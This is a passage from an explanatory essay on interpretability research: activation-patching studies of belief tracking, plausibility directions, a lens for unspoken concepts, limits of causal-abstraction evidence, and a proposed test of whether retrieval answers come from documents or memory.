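*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports interchange interventions on a much larger, general-purpose model, Llama 3 70B. In the test stories, two characters, such as Bob and Carla, each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. If Bob can't see Carla fill hers, the right answer about his belief is "unknown".

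In one story, Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee. Asked about Carla's belief about her own container, the model answers "coffee". The researchers proposed that it gets there in these steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as first or second.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the marks of the character and container that go with it.
3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, it looks for the drink with matching marks and finds that it is the second one.
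4. It uses "second drink" to look up the word "coffee".

The researchers call steps like the last two *lookbacks*. Lookbacks resemble the use of pointers in programming, where a program stores the address of some data and fetches the data only when needed.

To test the last step, the researchers wrote a second story in which Carla acts first and pours tea. They then copied activations from its last token before the answer into the original story. When they copied from layers after 56, the model answered "tea", so those activations held the finished answer. When they copied from layers 34–52, the model answered "beer", which neither story gives on its own, as with "blue" in the box example. Those activations held "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

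The evidence for the visibility part of the mechanism is less complete. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model can answer what Bob believes about her container. Copying activations from a story with that statement into one without it changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, so those activations affect the answer. But because the stories had only two characters, the researchers couldn't determine exactly what information the model retrieved. The results are consistent with it retrieving the mark of the character being observed.

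Each test used 80 stories that the model had already answered correctly, so the results show how it succeeds on such stories but don't measure how often. Prakash and colleagues found supporting evidence in two other models and another set of stories, but the mechanism found in these short stories may not be the one a model uses for a long document with many people in it.

### Telling the improbable from the impossible

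In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models represent how plausible an event is. They used sentences about events such as chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). They recorded activations at the full stop of each sentence, subtracted one category's activations from another's, and averaged the differences to get a direction for each pair of categories. They then classified new pairs of sentences by checking which sentence's activations lay further along the direction.

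In models with at least two billion parameters, this method worked as well as or better than comparing the probabilities the models gave the sentences. The directions also helped predict how people would judge an event. For each event, the table shows the chance that someone would call it possible, as estimated from Gemma 2 9B, and the share of people who did.

| Someone is about to stay awake for | From the directions | From sentence probability | People |
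|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

Sentence probability hardly distinguishes the three, perhaps because it also depends on how common the words are. The directions rank them correctly, although 25% is still far too high for staying awake for five years.

The main results come only from reading the activations. Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to influence what models wrote, but they call that evidence preliminary. Even using the directions reliably would not protect a model from most factual errors, because false claims are often plausible. For example, it is false but plausible that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature.

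### Swapping a word that the model never writes

The Anthropic paper looks for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. Its method, the *Jacobian lens*, finds a direction in the activations for each token in the model's vocabulary. The researchers measured how small changes in the activations affected the model's later output and averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. Moving the activations along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write that token at some point.

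Consider the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else alone:

new activations = old activations + (a − s) · v(spider) + (s − a) · v(ant)

Here s and a are the original amounts of "spider" and "ant", and v is the direction for each word. If s is 5 and a is 1, the activations end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

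Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first represents the animal and then works out the number of legs. This makes it less likely that the swap worked because the direction for "spider" already contained a little of the answer "8".

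Another experiment shows that a probe can mislead even when it finds the right concept, because most of what it reads can have little direct effect on the answer. The researchers trained probes for the unspoken concept in 90 questions and split each probe's direction into two parts. The part that the lens directions could account for typically explained only 10–15% of the probe direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of the questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the lens directions at their original values.

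The model can also use the same representation for several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" inside the model could change its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animics and numbers, the swap produced the predicted answer 76 times, and 101 times when applied at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may not find the directions it uses for them.

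Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter summary, compares these representations to the thoughts that people can describe, unlike automatic processes such as adjusting their posture. The paper takes no position on whether the models have experiences. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because its activations aren't public, but *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

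### From a successful edit to understanding

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls Othello-GPT a "compelling affirmative example" of a network with an internal model of something outside it. For people who think understanding consists of having a usable model, such results are evidence that test scores alone can't provide. The results also help answer Ned Block's worry about a machine that looks up its replies, since no stored game leads to an unreachable board. John Searle's argument is unaffected because it applies to any program, however it works.

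Even on the first view, a successful edit may prove less than it appears to, partly because researchers can choose how the network's activations correspond to the variables in the hypothesis. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if this mapping can be arbitrarily complex.

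For example, suppose every story produces different activations. A complicated enough mapping can identify the story from its activations and compute which room the box is in. To "move" the box, the mapping can pick activations that happen to produce the desired answer. Accuracy could be perfect even though only the mapping, and not the network, tracked the box.

The usual defence is to allow only simple mappings, especially linear ones. Sutter and colleagues object that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and that there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The case for linear mappings is partly practical. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though they have found some in small networks trained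 on simple tasks.

Othello-GPT shows the risk of relying on this rule. Someone who allowed only linear mappings and looked for black and white discs would have concluded that the network had no good representation of the board. A linear mapping would have worked if they had looked for a different variable. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a representation is missing.

The objection matters less when researchers have little room to fit the mapping to the result. Prakash and colleagues got the same effects when they copied the whole activation vector at a token. This requires no fitted mapping, although it can also carry over other information. Anthropic's researchers calculated their directions from general text before using them on the questions about spiders and countries. In other studies, researchers can choose the mapping on one set of examples and test it on another, preferably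 of a different kind. They can also look for an equally good mapping in a network with random weights. If they find one, the score is weak evidence of what the trained network has learned.

An edit can also put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. When Li and colleagues changed a disc in one layer of Othello-GPT, the next layer changed it back, presumably because the network still had the original list of moves, so they had to repeat the edit through the remaining layers. The result shows what the network does when researchers force a new board on it, which may not be exactly how it behaves in an ordinary game. Copying activations from a real run reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the copied activations may never occur together with the rest of the network's activations. A random change of the same size is a useful control. If it changes the answer just as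 often, the content of the original edit probably wasn't responsible.

Failed edits are hard to interpret too. A model may hold the same information in several places, so changing one copy might have no effect even if the model normally uses that copy. The result also depends on the edit's strength. In the country, month, animal and number trials, changing the strength raised successes from 76 to 101.

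The domains are also simple. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and a program can list every legal move, but no comparable list exists of everything a model would have to represent to explain why a company failed. The taxi networks described earlier gave almost perfect directions without a coherent map of Manhattan, so a good internal model in one domain doesn't guarantee one in another, even a fairly simple one.

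Most of the mechanisms also account for only part of the model's behavior. For three in ten of the unspoken-concept questions, swapping the concept in Sonnet 4.5 didn't produce the predicted answer. The model might have used a different mechanism to answer those questions, or the swap might have failed for technical reasons. A person checking a particular claim would need to know which mechanism produced it, and they can't learn that from an average over 50 questions.

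### A combined test for a system with retrieval

When a retrieval system cites a document, these methods could help determine whether its answer came from the document or from what the model had memorised. A combined test would change the document, the stored fact and the represented state separately, and observe which changes affect the answer.

Researchers could invent an archive and train an open model on text that places it in Paris. They would then give the model a document that also places it in Paris and ask which river flows through the archive's city. The expected answer is the Seine. They would ask about the river rather than the city because retrieval heads would let the model copy the city's name from the document.

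Starting from this case, the researchers would make one change at a time:

- **The document.** They replace Paris with London in the document. If the answer follows the document, it becomes the Thames.
- **The stored fact.** They use a copy of the model trained to place the archive in Vienna, but keep the document that says Paris. If the answer follows memory, it becomes the Danube.
- **The represented state.** They copy the activations thought to hold the archive's city from a run in which both the document and the stored fact say Rome. If the model uses those activations, the answer becomes the Tiber.

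The combination of results would be more informative than any one of them.

| Document changed | Stored fact changed | State changed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thames | Seine | Tiber | The answer comes from the document, by way of the represented city |
| Seine | Danube | Tiber | The answer comes from memory, even if it cites the document |
| Thames | Seine | Seine | The answer comes from the document, but the researchers have not found the representation that the model uses |

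In the second case, the original answer would have passed a citation check because the document did say Paris. But the system would have ignored the document, and it would give a wrong answer when the document contained newer information than the model's memory.

A real test would need many invented archives. The researchers could use half of them to find the activations that represent the city, then test on the other half. With 100 test cases and a 90% success rate, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. They would also need controls that should not affect the answer, such as rewording the document or copying activations from another run about Paris. If these often changed the answer, the edits would be damaging the model instead of changing which city it represents.

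The hardest part is changing the stored fact without changing anything else in the model. Training a copy of the model to place the archive in Vienna may also change how strongly the copy relies on documents, or which of its activations represent cities. The researchers could check for this by training another copy on the original fact for the same length of time, and by locating the relevant activations again in each copy.

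Outsiders could make only the first change when testing a commercial chatbot, by giving it altered documents. The other two require access to its weights and activations. A system with a separate world-model module would be easier to test, because the represented state is an entry in a table. A tester could change "Paris" to "Rome" there without first finding where the network represents the city.
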